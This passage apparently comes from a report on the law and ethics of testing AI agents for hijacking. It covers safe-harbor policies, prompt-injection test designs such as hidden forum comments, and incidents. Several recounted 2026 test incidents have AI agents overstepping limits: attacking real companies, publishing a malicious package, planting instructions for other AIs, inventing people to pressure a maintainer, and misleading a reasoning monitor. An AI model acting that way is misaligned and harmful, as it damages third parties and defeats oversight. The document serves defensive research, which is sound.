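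**The public forum test (case 3)** is harder to defend. In her favor, the planted comment only directs agents to visit a counting page, and the American policy depends on whether she designed the work to avoid harm, not on whether harm occurred. But she can't know what the agents were doing when they read the comment. Most would lose a few seconds, though one might abandon a booking halfway through. The definition requires work designed to avoid "any" harm, and a prosecutor could reasonably say that a test on strangers she can't identify or warn doesn't meet it.

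In Belgium she would probably lose. She could have shown that the flaw exists by testing her own agent, and the agency forbids extending a test once a small demonstration is possible. She might reply that she wanted to know how many agents in daily use would obey, a real research question that no private test can answer, but the law protects what is necessary to verify and report a flaw, not to measure how common it is. She also can't notify the organizations responsible if she doesn't know whose agents visited.

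It is unclear in both countries whether planted instructions count as social engineering or malicious software, because they deceive a program rather than a person and aren't a program. If a Portuguese court extended either term to cover them, the tester would lose all protection, because the ban there is absolute. She would have difficulty under Germany's draft too, since it also requires that her actions be necessary and that she intend to inform someone responsible.

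### Hoping for a bounty

The word "solely" is better read as allowing a tester to be paid. Her purpose in getting into the system is to test it, and money is her reason for doing that kind of work. Read literally, the word would exclude a person who tests an agent both to find a flaw and to earn $5,000, because she has two purposes. But that reading would also exclude every salaried security researcher, and the Justice Department is very unlikely to have meant to protect only volunteers. The department's example also supports the better reading, because the threat, not the payment, makes extortion bad faith.

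However, the policy doesn't state this explicitly, and the CFAA treats private financial gain as an aggravating factor. A tester can reduce the risk by working within a company's published bounty program, where the company has offered the money in advance and usually permits the testing.

Belgium has made that precaution a rule. A tester may not try to make money from what she found, whether from the organization or from anyone else, unless they explicitly agreed on a reward beforehand. She may therefore hope for a bounty if the program already exists. If the product has no bounty program and she asks the company what the flaw is worth, she risks losing her protection, even if she asks politely and would have handed over the details anyway.

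Portugal's law is stricter as written. It does not protect people who act for economic advantage, though it allows ordinary pay for their professional work. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, summarizes this as a ban on improper gain. A full-time bounty hunter could argue that rewards are her professional pay, but a student who does the same work at the weekend for the same reward has a weaker argument. The Portuguese courts may well resolve this difference, but until they do, a student who wants to be certain of protection would have to refuse the reward.

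## Safe harbor: what AI companies promise to testers

A tester who breaks no law can still violate the terms of service she accepted when she opened her account. Those terms often forbid what she needs to do, such as getting around a model's safeguards. The company can sue her for breach of contract or, much more easily, close her account. Some companies have therefore published a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against testers who meet certain conditions. These promises vary considerably in what they cover, and most leave the company free to close the account.

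### Terms of service and closed accounts

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited many of the techniques that researchers had used to find flaws in AI models. Breaking such terms is probably not a crime in itself, but it is a breach of contract. A court normally awards a company only what the breach cost it, which is very little if a tester typed prompts into her own account. But hiQ had a judgment entered against it for breaking LinkedIn's user agreement, so a tester can't dismiss the threat of a lawsuit.

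Midjourney, which makes an image generator, told users that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You." Longpre and colleagues thought companies had begun using such terms to deter research into copying.

For a company, closing a tester's account is cheaper than suing her and doesn't require a judge. Losing the account can end a research project, because AI agents nearly always require one. The tester can't repeat an attack to confirm it or check whether a fix works, and she may need the same account for unrelated research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes a possible ban as an implicit threat that discourages safety research.

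Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended people doing public interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies acted reasonably. They also wrote that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. A tester therefore faces a risk she can't easily estimate. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers might respond by choosing safer subjects, such as harmless prompt attacks instead of tests of tool use. That would be bad for agent security, which depends on how models use tools.

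This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who wanted the rules changed, though it also leaves out everyone who gave up before starting. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre mentioned another worry, that upsetting a company might keep a researcher from getting a job there later, which a safe harbor can do little to prevent.

### The 2024 proposal

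Longpre and 22 co-authors compared the policies of seven companies, Cohere and the six whose terms they had criticized. They found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process for suspended accounts, and only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement decisions. Where companies had a safe harbor, it mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith.

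Under the proposal, companies would offer testers a legal safe harbor and a "technical safe harbor", the paper's term for account protection. Both would cover research into any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, including racial bias and hijacking.

Under the **legal safe harbor**, a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research within its rules of engagement, which cover what people may test, how they may test it, and what they must report. It would declare the research authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, and waive copyright claims for circumvention and any terms of service that conflict with the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, is that the company not be the only judge of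 good faith.

Under **account protection**, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, would not restrict research because it was bad for business, and would reinstate people it had wrongly suspended. This commitment is weaker than the legal one, and probably has to be, because companies rely partly on automated systems to flag accounts, which will sometimes flag the wrong people. Companies decide whether to sue case by case, after their lawyers have reviewed the facts.

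In return, the researcher would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. She would not disrupt services, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

Companies would need some way to tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that they let universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource approve researchers on their behalf. Each organization would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. A company that didn't want to give up that much control could instead offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.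 The paper's appendix combines the two ideas:

1. Before she starts, the researcher registers her name, institution, access key and timetable, and lists the forbidden topics that she plans to test.
2. She reports any flaws through the same platform, so that the company can connect them with her registration.
3. If the company flags her account, it looks for the registration. If there isn't one, it may suspend her. If there is, it checks whether a recognized institution stands behind her, whether her activity matches the plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules.
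4. If the company suspends her anyway, she can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within a fixed time such as 30 days.

The third step suits agent hijacking poorly because it favors people backed by a university or well-known laboratory, and the best attackers in public contests are hard to identify in advance. For hijacking, it would be better to judge testers by their record of valid reports, regardless of employer. Vetting bodies that are held responsible for misuse may also become cautious and approve mostly safe projects by people they know.

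### What companies have adopted since

OpenAI responded first. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbor in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if testers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted when it published the researchers' summary. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relies on the same survey of seven companies, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

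The most complete text now available is HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January 2026, which HackerOne's customers can add to their programs. A company that adopts it declares that good-faith AI research on its own systems is authorized. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even if she bypassed technical measures, and exempts her "on a limited basis" from terms that would interfere with the research.

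HackerOne's definition of good faith is broader than the Justice Department's in two ways that matter to AI testers. It covers "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so a researcher who studies bias doesn't have to argue that bias is a security flaw. It also leaves out the word "solely", so a tester who also wants a bounty or a publication has less need to justify her motives. Testers still may not withhold their findings until someone pays, take sensitive data, or copy the system to build a competing product.

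The weak point of HackerOne's AI safe harbor is adoption, because companies have to opt in, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programs. The announcement of the AI version named no company that had adopted it. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic's bounty policy, which HackerOne hosts, contains a different clause that Anthropic wrote.

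This table compares the proposal with HackerOne's statement and accompanying guidance, and with the policy that Anthropic published in May 2026.

| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI framework | Anthropic's bounty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorizes testing** | Yes, under the CFAA and state laws | Yes, on systems the company owns or controls | Not expressly; promises no legal action |
| **Copyright claims** | Company gives them up | No legal action for bypassing technical measures | Covered by the promise of no legal action |
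| **Contract claims** | Company waives its terms for the research | Limited exemption from the terms | No waiver, but no legal action |
| **Protects accounts** | Reasonable efforts, appeal and reinstatement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| **Safety as well as security** | Yes | Yes | No; jailbreaks and harmful content are out of scope |
| **Agents** | Yes, if in scope | Yes, if in scope | Flaws in code, including the coding agent Claude Code; planted instructions not mentioned |
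| **Publication** | After an agreed time, usually 90 days | Not mentioned | After written confirmation, with no deadline in the policy |
| **Judge of good faith** | Not the company alone | Company and tester should try to agree | Anthropic alone |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against a tester over her research if she makes what it judges, "in our sole determination", to be a good-faith effort to follow its policy. This discretion is less worrying than it sounds, because Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if she keeps to its guidelines. But the guidelines also require her to comply with all applicable laws at all times. Nobody can be sure how the CFAA applies to planted text, so she can't be sure that she meets this condition. Anthropic could fix much of this problem by stating that testing within the guidelines is authorized.

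The policy excludes problems with "model content and responses", though Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks by email. A successful injection depends partly on how the model responds and partly on what the product lets it do, so it is unclear whether the policy excludes a given hijack. A tester would be wise to ask first, using the address Anthropic gives for such questions.

Anthropic is more generous about flaws that affect several companies. It promises never to restrict testers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations, which is useful when one attack template works on many models. But under the same policy, testers must not reveal a flaw to any third party without Anthropic's written permission. This probably means that a tester can tell a competitor about the competitor's flaw but not about Anthropic's. If the same template exploits both, though, describing the competitor's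 flaw reveals most of Anthropic's.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI covers agents the most explicitly. In March 2026, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of text that reliably hijacks a user's agent. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program covers the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex, among other products. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in private campaigns.

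The legal terms are harder to find. Neither the program's announcement nor OpenAI's disclosure policy makes any promise about lawsuits or accounts. The policy welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but refers them elsewhere for the rules. SecurityWeek reported that the safety program follows the rules of the older security bounty, with additions. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that when the older bounty opened, testers had to keep flaws confidential until OpenAI authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes only to the rewards.

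#### Google, Meta and Microsoft

The 2024 survey by Longpre and colleagues is a weak guide to what Google and Meta promise today, because both may have changed their terms since. At the time, Meta had a safe harbor for security and privacy problems, including ways to extract training data from Llama 2, but Meta alone decided whether a tester had acted in good faith. It offered no appeal against suspension. The survey's text lists Google among the companies with safe harbors, but its table shows none for Google. Google explained some enforcement decisions to users but offered no appeal. The survey covered chatbots and image generators, so its findings don't settle how either company would treat a test of an agent.

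Microsoft was not in the survey. Its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts software projects, has one of the stronger clauses for ordinary security research. GitHub treats research within its policy as authorized under the CFAA and the DMCA, allows a limited exemption from its site policies, and won't sue or call the police over "accidental or good faith violations". Protection for accidental violations matters because hijack tests often have results that the tester didn't expect. *Safe Harbor*, a model clause that any company may copy, also includes it. But GitHub's terms apply only to GitHub, so a tester of Microsoft's own assistants can't rely on them.

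### What a company cannot promise

A safe harbor binds only the company that makes it. HackerOne's statement specifies that adopters can't authorize research on other people's AI systems and that it doesn't bind third parties. Agents constantly deal with third parties. An agent's maker can permit a tester to attack the agent, but can't consent for the user whose files the agent opens, the forum that carries the planted text or the bank that receives the order. Power Ventures had the reverse problem because it had its users' consent but not Facebook's.

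GitHub has a partial solution. If a report affects another company, GitHub may share the substance without identifying the tester, but only after it has notified her and obtained the other company's promise not to take legal action against her. AI companies could do the same with the shops, banks and software firms that their agents connect to. This would work only for flaws that a tester has already reported, and the other company could refuse to make the promise.

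A company's promise does not bind prosecutors either. Longpre and colleagues note that their legal safe harbor would protect researchers from civil claims but not criminal ones, and they recommend that governments provide separate protection. The wording of the promise can still matter in a criminal case. The CFAA's access offense requires access without authorization, so a company that declares testing authorized removes much of the basis for a charge involving its own computers. A promise only not to sue leaves open whether the testing was authorized, so HackerOne's wording protects testers better than Anthropic's, even though both companies' lawyers may have meant the same thing.

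A company can also change its policy. Anthropic reserves the right to amend its policy at any time, although flaws that a tester has already disclosed stay under the old version. It has also closed an earlier disclosure program to new submissions while continuing to handle existing reports. Such arrangements are fair to people who have reported something, but a tester who is partway through an experiment and has nothing to report yet may lose her protection. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should never remove a safe harbor retroactively and should protect good-faith research by default, whether or not the tester has accepted terms or filed a report. But the safe harbor statement itself applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", which a company could read as excluding tests that led to no report.

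### The shop and the second account

**The shop or the bank (case 4).** The tester hijacks her own agent while it is logged in to her own account at a shop. If the agent's maker has adopted HackerOne's framework, it has authorized her attack on the agent, but the shop has made no such promise. The shop can cancel her order, close her account or enforce its terms against her. A bank may freeze her money if an odd transfer looks like fraud.

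The shop's terms can also affect her protection against the AI company. OpenAI requires testers to respect third parties' terms when they test risks from MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. If her agent reaches the shop through MCP and the shop forbids automated orders, her test breaks OpenAI's rules as well as the shop's. Anthropic requires her to comply with the law but doesn't mention other companies' terms, so breaking the shop's terms would not by itself disqualify her there. OpenAI's rule is understandable, since the company can't invite people to break agreements with its business partners. But the rule lets shops rule out realistic tests of agents that buy things, even when the tester uses only her own account and money.

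**The second account (case 5).** The company notices attack text and bans the tester, who then opens a new account to finish her work. Account protection would help her with the ban but not with the second account. Under the 2024 proposal, she would appeal, and the company would reinstate her if it found her research was in good faith. The proposal doesn't give her permission to continue under another email address while she waits. If she hadn't registered her project, the company could suspend her without further checks.

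Current promises give her less than that. Anthropic tells bounty hunters to open accounts with an email address that HackerOne supplies and to mark their web traffic with their HackerOne name. Anthropic could use this information to recognize testers before banning them, but it doesn't promise to. If she opened a second account under an unrelated address, she would break the rule and find it harder to claim good faith.

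She has a better argument under HackerOne's framework, because the company has exempted research from terms that interfere with it and promised not to sue researchers for bypassing technical measures. The company would answer that the exemption is limited and that a personal ban overrides a general invitation. HackerOne tells researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful, which clearly includes evading a ban.

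OpenAI's program accepts reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans, so the tester could report a weakness that let her back in. That doesn't give her permission to use the weakness for weeks to look for something else. Her safest course is to report her incomplete findings and appeal the ban. If the company offers no appeal and ignores her report, the flaw may stay unfixed, and she has no good legal option.

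### Why companies want to keep control

Companies have good reason to be wary of open permission because attackers can pose as researchers. A criminal refining an email attack tests it on his own agent first, and to the company this looks exactly like honest testing. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty with account protection. They answer that a safe harbor depends on the tester's conduct, which a company or court can examine afterwards. An attacker who uses what he finds has broken the rules and has no protection.

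That answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans. A company loses almost nothing by promising not to sue honest testers, because it can still sue everyone else. But if it leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates, an attacker can keep improving his attack. Yet a ban does little to stop a criminal who can open another account in minutes, while an honest tester who obeys it has to stop. Longpre and colleagues argue that the present rules discourage honest people from studying flaws that criminals go on exploiting, but they admit that these trade-offs need more empirical study.

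As a reasonable compromise, a company could pause the account instead of closing it, tell the tester why, and have a person review the case within days. A tester who used dummy data and has a record of valid reports should usually get her account back. The company could be much stricter with topics such as biological weapons, where a model's answer can itself be dangerous, than with a test in which an agent sends a dummy file to its owner.

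**Users' privacy** is a concern because a careless test may expose other people's messages. The researchers' proposal would require a tester to stop as soon as she sees such data. Anthropic's guidelines likewise forbid her to keep it and ask her to report accidental access. A safe harbor with clear privacy rules may protect users better than a general ban, which doesn't cover what a tester should do with a stranger's email.

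**Load on the service** matters more for AI than for most websites because every request uses expensive computing power. Anthropic forbids tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic". But hijacks work only some of the time, and a tester may need dozens of attempts to measure how often one succeeds. If companies published a limit on attempts, testers would know how much testing is allowed. Most would have to pay for their own usage anyway, which limits the burden.

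Companies have also argued that **model behavior doesn't suit a bounty program**. When OpenAI's program opened in 2023, Bugcrowd, the platform that runs it, said that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a fair reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't justify exposing people who report them to the risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI has since begun accepting reports of agent hijacking in a public program, even though hijacks don't have simple fixes either.

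### Invited testers or open permission

Instead of making a general promise, a company can choose its testers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside testers, who apply, undergo vetting and work on projects OpenAI commissions, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. For its bounty on biological risks, OpenAI selects applicants and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to test its defenses alongside its staff. Anthropic has also run private bounty programs, including one for flaws in its models.

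Invited testers have express permission, which settles most legal questions about authorization for the company's own systems. The company can also give them things it doesn't give the public, such as unreleased models, free usage or a look at how its filters work. Longpre and colleagues agree that rigorous research often needs this deeper access, and that outside testers of a finished product can't always tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

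They object that companies choose their own critics. Researchers had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application, and some applicants never heard back. A tester who wants another invitation has a reason to soften her criticism, and one who has signed a nondisclosure agreement may be unable to publish what she finds. Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have the same conflict of interest. None of this proves that invited testers find less than uninvited ones, and no study has compared what the two groups find in the same product.

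Whether testing should be invitation-only or open to the public probably depends on the flaw. Invitations make sense for biological risks, where few people have the expertise and publishing the results could be dangerous. Public testing seems better suited to agent hijacking, because the skill is widely scattered and a tester can do a great deal with her own account and dummy data. A small invited team could easily leave out the few people who would find the most powerful attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic run both kinds of program, but public testers need a promise about their accounts more than invited testers do, because the company already knows the invited testers by name.

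## Reckless demonstration: when proving a flaw harms others

A safe harbor protects a tester only while she follows its rules, and many of those rules protect people who never agreed to her test. Short of intending to harm them, the worst thing she can do to them is a reckless demonstration, which means proving a flaw exists even though she knows that doing so puts them at serious risk.

### What makes a demonstration reckless

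Criminal law has a similar idea. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, whatever the outcome. A tester who plants a destructive instruction on a busy website is reckless even if no agent reads it, although the CFAA's reckless damage offense applies only if damage follows.

Suppose someone puts hidden text on a web page telling agents to delete their users' backup folders. She acts with malice if she wants strangers to lose their backups. She is reckless if she doesn't want that but knows it may happen and leaves the page up to see what happens. She is negligent if she wrongly assumes the page is private, when a careful tester would have checked the setting. If she runs the test on her own machine with a dummy folder and publishes a video of it, she has made a contained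 demonstration, which may alarm thousands of people but puts nobody's files at risk.

A company may well be angrier about the video than about a dangerous test that nobody noticed, so its anger is a poor measure of whether a tester was reckless.

### Amazon Q, Linux and Kraken

In July 2025 a hacker added a destructive prompt to Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant for code editors. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that the prompt instructed the assistant to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains that the hacker used an access token with too many permissions to change the assistant's public source code. Amazon's release process then shipped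 the change to customers automatically. According to CyberInsider (2025), thousands of users downloaded that version, which stayed available for at least two days. A syntax error kept the planted code from running, and AWS found no damage to customers' systems but still told customers to remove the version.

The hacker said that the wiper was "designed to be defective", as a warning and a test of whether Amazon would admit to bad security. If so, the act wasn't malicious, but it still looks reckless. The payload was written to wipe computers, and customers' only protection was a deliberate mistake that an Amazon engineer might have noticed and corrected. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* judged the risk of wiping to be low, which helps the hacker's case somewhat. But a harmless line of text would have proved the same access at almost no risk.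 The hacker may also have made up the claim that the mistake was deliberate after the fact. A security researcher searched public logs and found no support for another part of the hacker's story, about getting administrator credentials by submitting a proposed change.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux developers deliberately faulty patches (proposed changes to the code) to test whether reviewers would accept them. Linux runs on a large share of the world's servers, so a serious fault could have spread widely. The Linux Foundation's report found that the researchers used false identities, as quoted in a reply on a developers' mailing list (Machek, 2021). None of the faulty code reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

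The University of Minnesota project made extra work for Linux developers. The Linux Foundation's advisory board had to recheck 435 contributions connected with the university, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports. In its 2021 *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, the university's computer science department apologized for an "inappropriately designed" project. Whether the researchers were reckless toward Linux users depends on how reliably they could have stopped a faulty patch once a reviewer had accepted it. They did use the reviewers without consent, though reviewers who knew about the test would have looked harder and spoiled it. The usual solution is to get permission from the people in charge without telling the individual reviewers, as companies do when they send their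 own staff fake phishing emails. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* notes that the board recommended writing a best-practices document together with researchers.

In June 2024 a researcher from CertiK, a blockchain security company, reported a flaw in the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken that credited users with deposits they hadn't completed. Protos' *CertiK returns funds on its own terms after hacking Kraken for $3M* says the first report described a discrepancy of $4, which Kraken's security chief, Nick Percoco, considered enough to earn a bounty. Kraken then found that three accounts had used the flaw to withdraw almost $3 million. Percoco said the researcher had shared the flaw with two other people, according to SC Media's *CertiK researchers accused of stealing $3M before reporting crypto bug*.

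Kraken said that CertiK refused to return the money when asked. CertiK denied extortion and accused Kraken of threatening its employees. The Defiant reported that the two companies also disagreed about which coins CertiK owed and how many of each. Kraken eventually got its money back, minus a small amount lost to fees, according to Blockworks' *Kraken’s CSO confirms CertiK returned funds with a ‘small amount’ lost*.

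The withdrawals came out of Kraken's own treasury, so this dispute is more about how much a tester may take to prove a flaw than about danger to bystanders. Whether an exchange would notice someone draining millions is a separate question from whether the flaw exists. One could argue that a $4 test can't show this, but CertiK could have asked Kraken for permission to test it.

### A 2026 case in which the tester was an agent

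The closest counterpart among AI agents is a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of Claude Mythos 5 that went beyond its scope. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers all seven models in that exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

One agent left malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. It also proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it, a more aggressive version of what the Minnesota researchers had done. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and by alert people rather than technical barriers.

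AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also says it didn't foresee agents targeting real people. If that account is accurate, its mistake was closer to negligence than to recklessness.

### Why agent tests are hard to contain

A tester who plants text in public, unlike one who breaks into a chosen server, doesn't know which agents will read it. The next one could be a hobbyist's experiment or an assistant with access to a company's payroll. The same text can also affect agents differently. When asked to "open this link", one agent might visit the page harmlessly, while another might include private details in the web address.

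Agents may also pass the text on. An agent that summarizes a forum thread might copy the hidden instruction into an email, a shared document or its own long-term memory, where another agent could read it later. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages with directions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Even after deleting her original comment, the tester can't remove copies she doesn't know about.

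Many of an agent's actions are hard to undo. It can't unsend an email, and a payment may take weeks to recover. A person who falls for a trick may notice something odd and stop halfway, but an agent that falls for one can finish in seconds while its user is asleep.

Because hijacks are unreliable, testers are also tempted to leave an instruction up longer and in busier places. If it works one time in fifty, many agents must read it before the tester gets a convincing result.

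### The public forum, without the public

In the public forum test (case 3), the tester uses a comment to ask agents only to visit a page where she counts arrivals. This is probably not reckless, since she has little reason to expect serious harm from a page visit. It is still an experiment on strangers, and small changes would make it much worse. If she asked agents to post copies of the comment elsewhere, or to send a message from the user's account, she would know that she could no longer control the result. A test can also become reckless partway through, for example if she sees from her counting page that visiting agents are sending along pieces of private conversations and, now knowing the risk, leaves the comment up to collect more.

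She could prove nearly everything she wants to prove without involving strangers:

1. She sets up a private copy of the forum on her own server, behind a password. Free forum software makes this fairly easy.
2. She opens test accounts with the agent products that she wants to study and fills them with marker data. These are made-up files containing random codes that exist nowhere else, so if a code turns up on her server, she knows exactly where it came from.
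3. She posts the hidden comment. It asks the agent for a harmless action, such as fetching a page on her server and including one of the codes in the request.
4. She has each agent read the thread many times, with the comment and without it. If 15 of 100 runs send the code when the comment is there, and none of 100 do when it isn't, she has shown both the flaw and roughly how often it works.
5. She deletes the comment, clears the agents' memories and keeps her logs.

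The action should be harmless even if the password fails and a stranger's agent gets in. She can add a line telling agents to ignore the comment unless they are using her test account, but a model may not follow it, so it's a poor substitute for the password.

A researcher can't learn from a private test how many agents in daily use would be hijacked, but she can estimate this if the forum's owner tells her how many visits come from agents. With 10,000 such visits a month and a success rate of 15%, about 1,500 would end in a hijack. The estimate is rough because the forum's visitors will be a different mix of agents from those she tested, but it is usually good enough to decide whether the flaw needs fixing. Contest organizers build simulated websites and inboxes for the same reason.

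### When AI companies' own tests reached real systems

Testers increasingly use AI agents to probe systems, and the largest AI companies have found these agents hard to contain. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all entered third parties' systems during security tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes OpenAI's incident partly to models that kept working on tasks they could not solve and searched other companies' systems for answers.

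The incidents at the other three companies involved tests from the same outside firm, Irregular. The exercises asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were supposed to be offline, but a setup error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports what the company found when it went through 141,006 test runs:

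- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that the model had never heard of.
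- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of test runs that its first scan had missed. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

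Google's case also began with a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini got into three companies' systems in May by guessing passwords or using publicly available login details. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Meta's model exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026). The article also reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its own breach.

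Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior by the models. Since September, it has attributed them partly to "recklessness", which it defines as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task" (Anthropic, 2026). This definition covers a model's conduct but not what the model knew, which is hard to establish. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the internet was real, it mostly behaved the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

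How blameworthy a human tester is depends heavily on what she knew. Early in 2026, she might not have foreseen that an agent would stray from its target and attack a stranger. These reports have since made that risk public. If she now gives a capable hacking agent an open connection and a vague target, and someone is hurt, she will often have been reckless rather than merely negligent.

The incidents also suggest what she should do instead.

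Testers should block an agent's internet access with a setting outside the agent that it can't change, then check that the block works. This is much safer than relying on a sentence in the agent's instructions. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access. This turned out to be false, which made matters worse because the models mistook real systems for simulated ones.

Prompts should state what is in scope, which none of Anthropic's four prompts did. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Instructions help with some models, but the result for Mythos 5 shows that they aren't enough on their own.

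**Use names and addresses that she controls.** Inventing a company name isn't enough if a real company already has it.

**The agent should have a way to finish.** Some of AISI's runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible unless the agent went out of bounds. A tester should solve the exercise herself first, or at least tell the agent that it may give up.

Testers should monitor an agent's actions as they happen and give little weight to its explanations. Anthropic tried an automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning after the event, and the monitor concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. AISI noticed its own incident through general network monitoring and shut everything down within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

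Choosing a newer or better-behaved model is not enough to prevent harm. In a simulated version of the software package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later Claude models still did so about 30% of the time. The research model may also have stopped by chance, since it continued in most reruns. A single report that a model stopped, such as Google's, is therefore weak evidence that it would stop again.

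### The limits that companies set

Rules of engagement usually contain a few limits that would have prevented most of this harm. These limits come from ordinary security testing and need some adjustment for agents.

| Limit | In a test of an agent | A case that went past it |
|---|---|---|
| Own accounts only | Hijack agents only on accounts that the tester owns or has permission to use | The Amazon Q prompt went out to customers |
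| Least proof needed | Take one marker file, not a mailbox | CertiK's $4 grew to almost $3 million |
| Stop at personal data | End the run, report what appeared and delete the copy | Opus 4.7 downloaded real users' data in bulk |
| No persistence | Leave nothing behind that keeps working, such as a hidden account or text in an agent's memory | Agents in AISI's tests reused what an earlier agent had left |

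"Least proof," the easiest of these to misread, should limit what each run puts at risk, not the number of runs. This is because measuring how often a hijack works takes many attempts, and a hundred runs against the tester's own dummy files harm nobody.

The ban on persistence conflicts with some legitimate research, because an agent's long-term memory can be the flaw. To show that a planted instruction survives into a later session, the tester has to plant one and wait. She can do this in her own account and erase the memory afterwards, so a sensible rule would forbid persistence only in systems that other people use.

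Programs also expect testers to account for what they did. CryptoSlate's *CertiK reveals it found Kraken vulnerability and will return funds* reports that Kraken asked for the money back along with a full account of the researchers' activities, which it described as normal for bounty programs. For agents, a full account should include the complete log of every run, because the tester may not know everything her agent did until she reads it.

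### Flaws that companies ignore until someone shows them live

Some people defend demonstrating flaws on live systems. They argue that a company can easily dismiss a report about a dummy file in a test account as theoretical, but has to act when real customers are hijacked. In their view, a small, public harm now may prevent a large one later.

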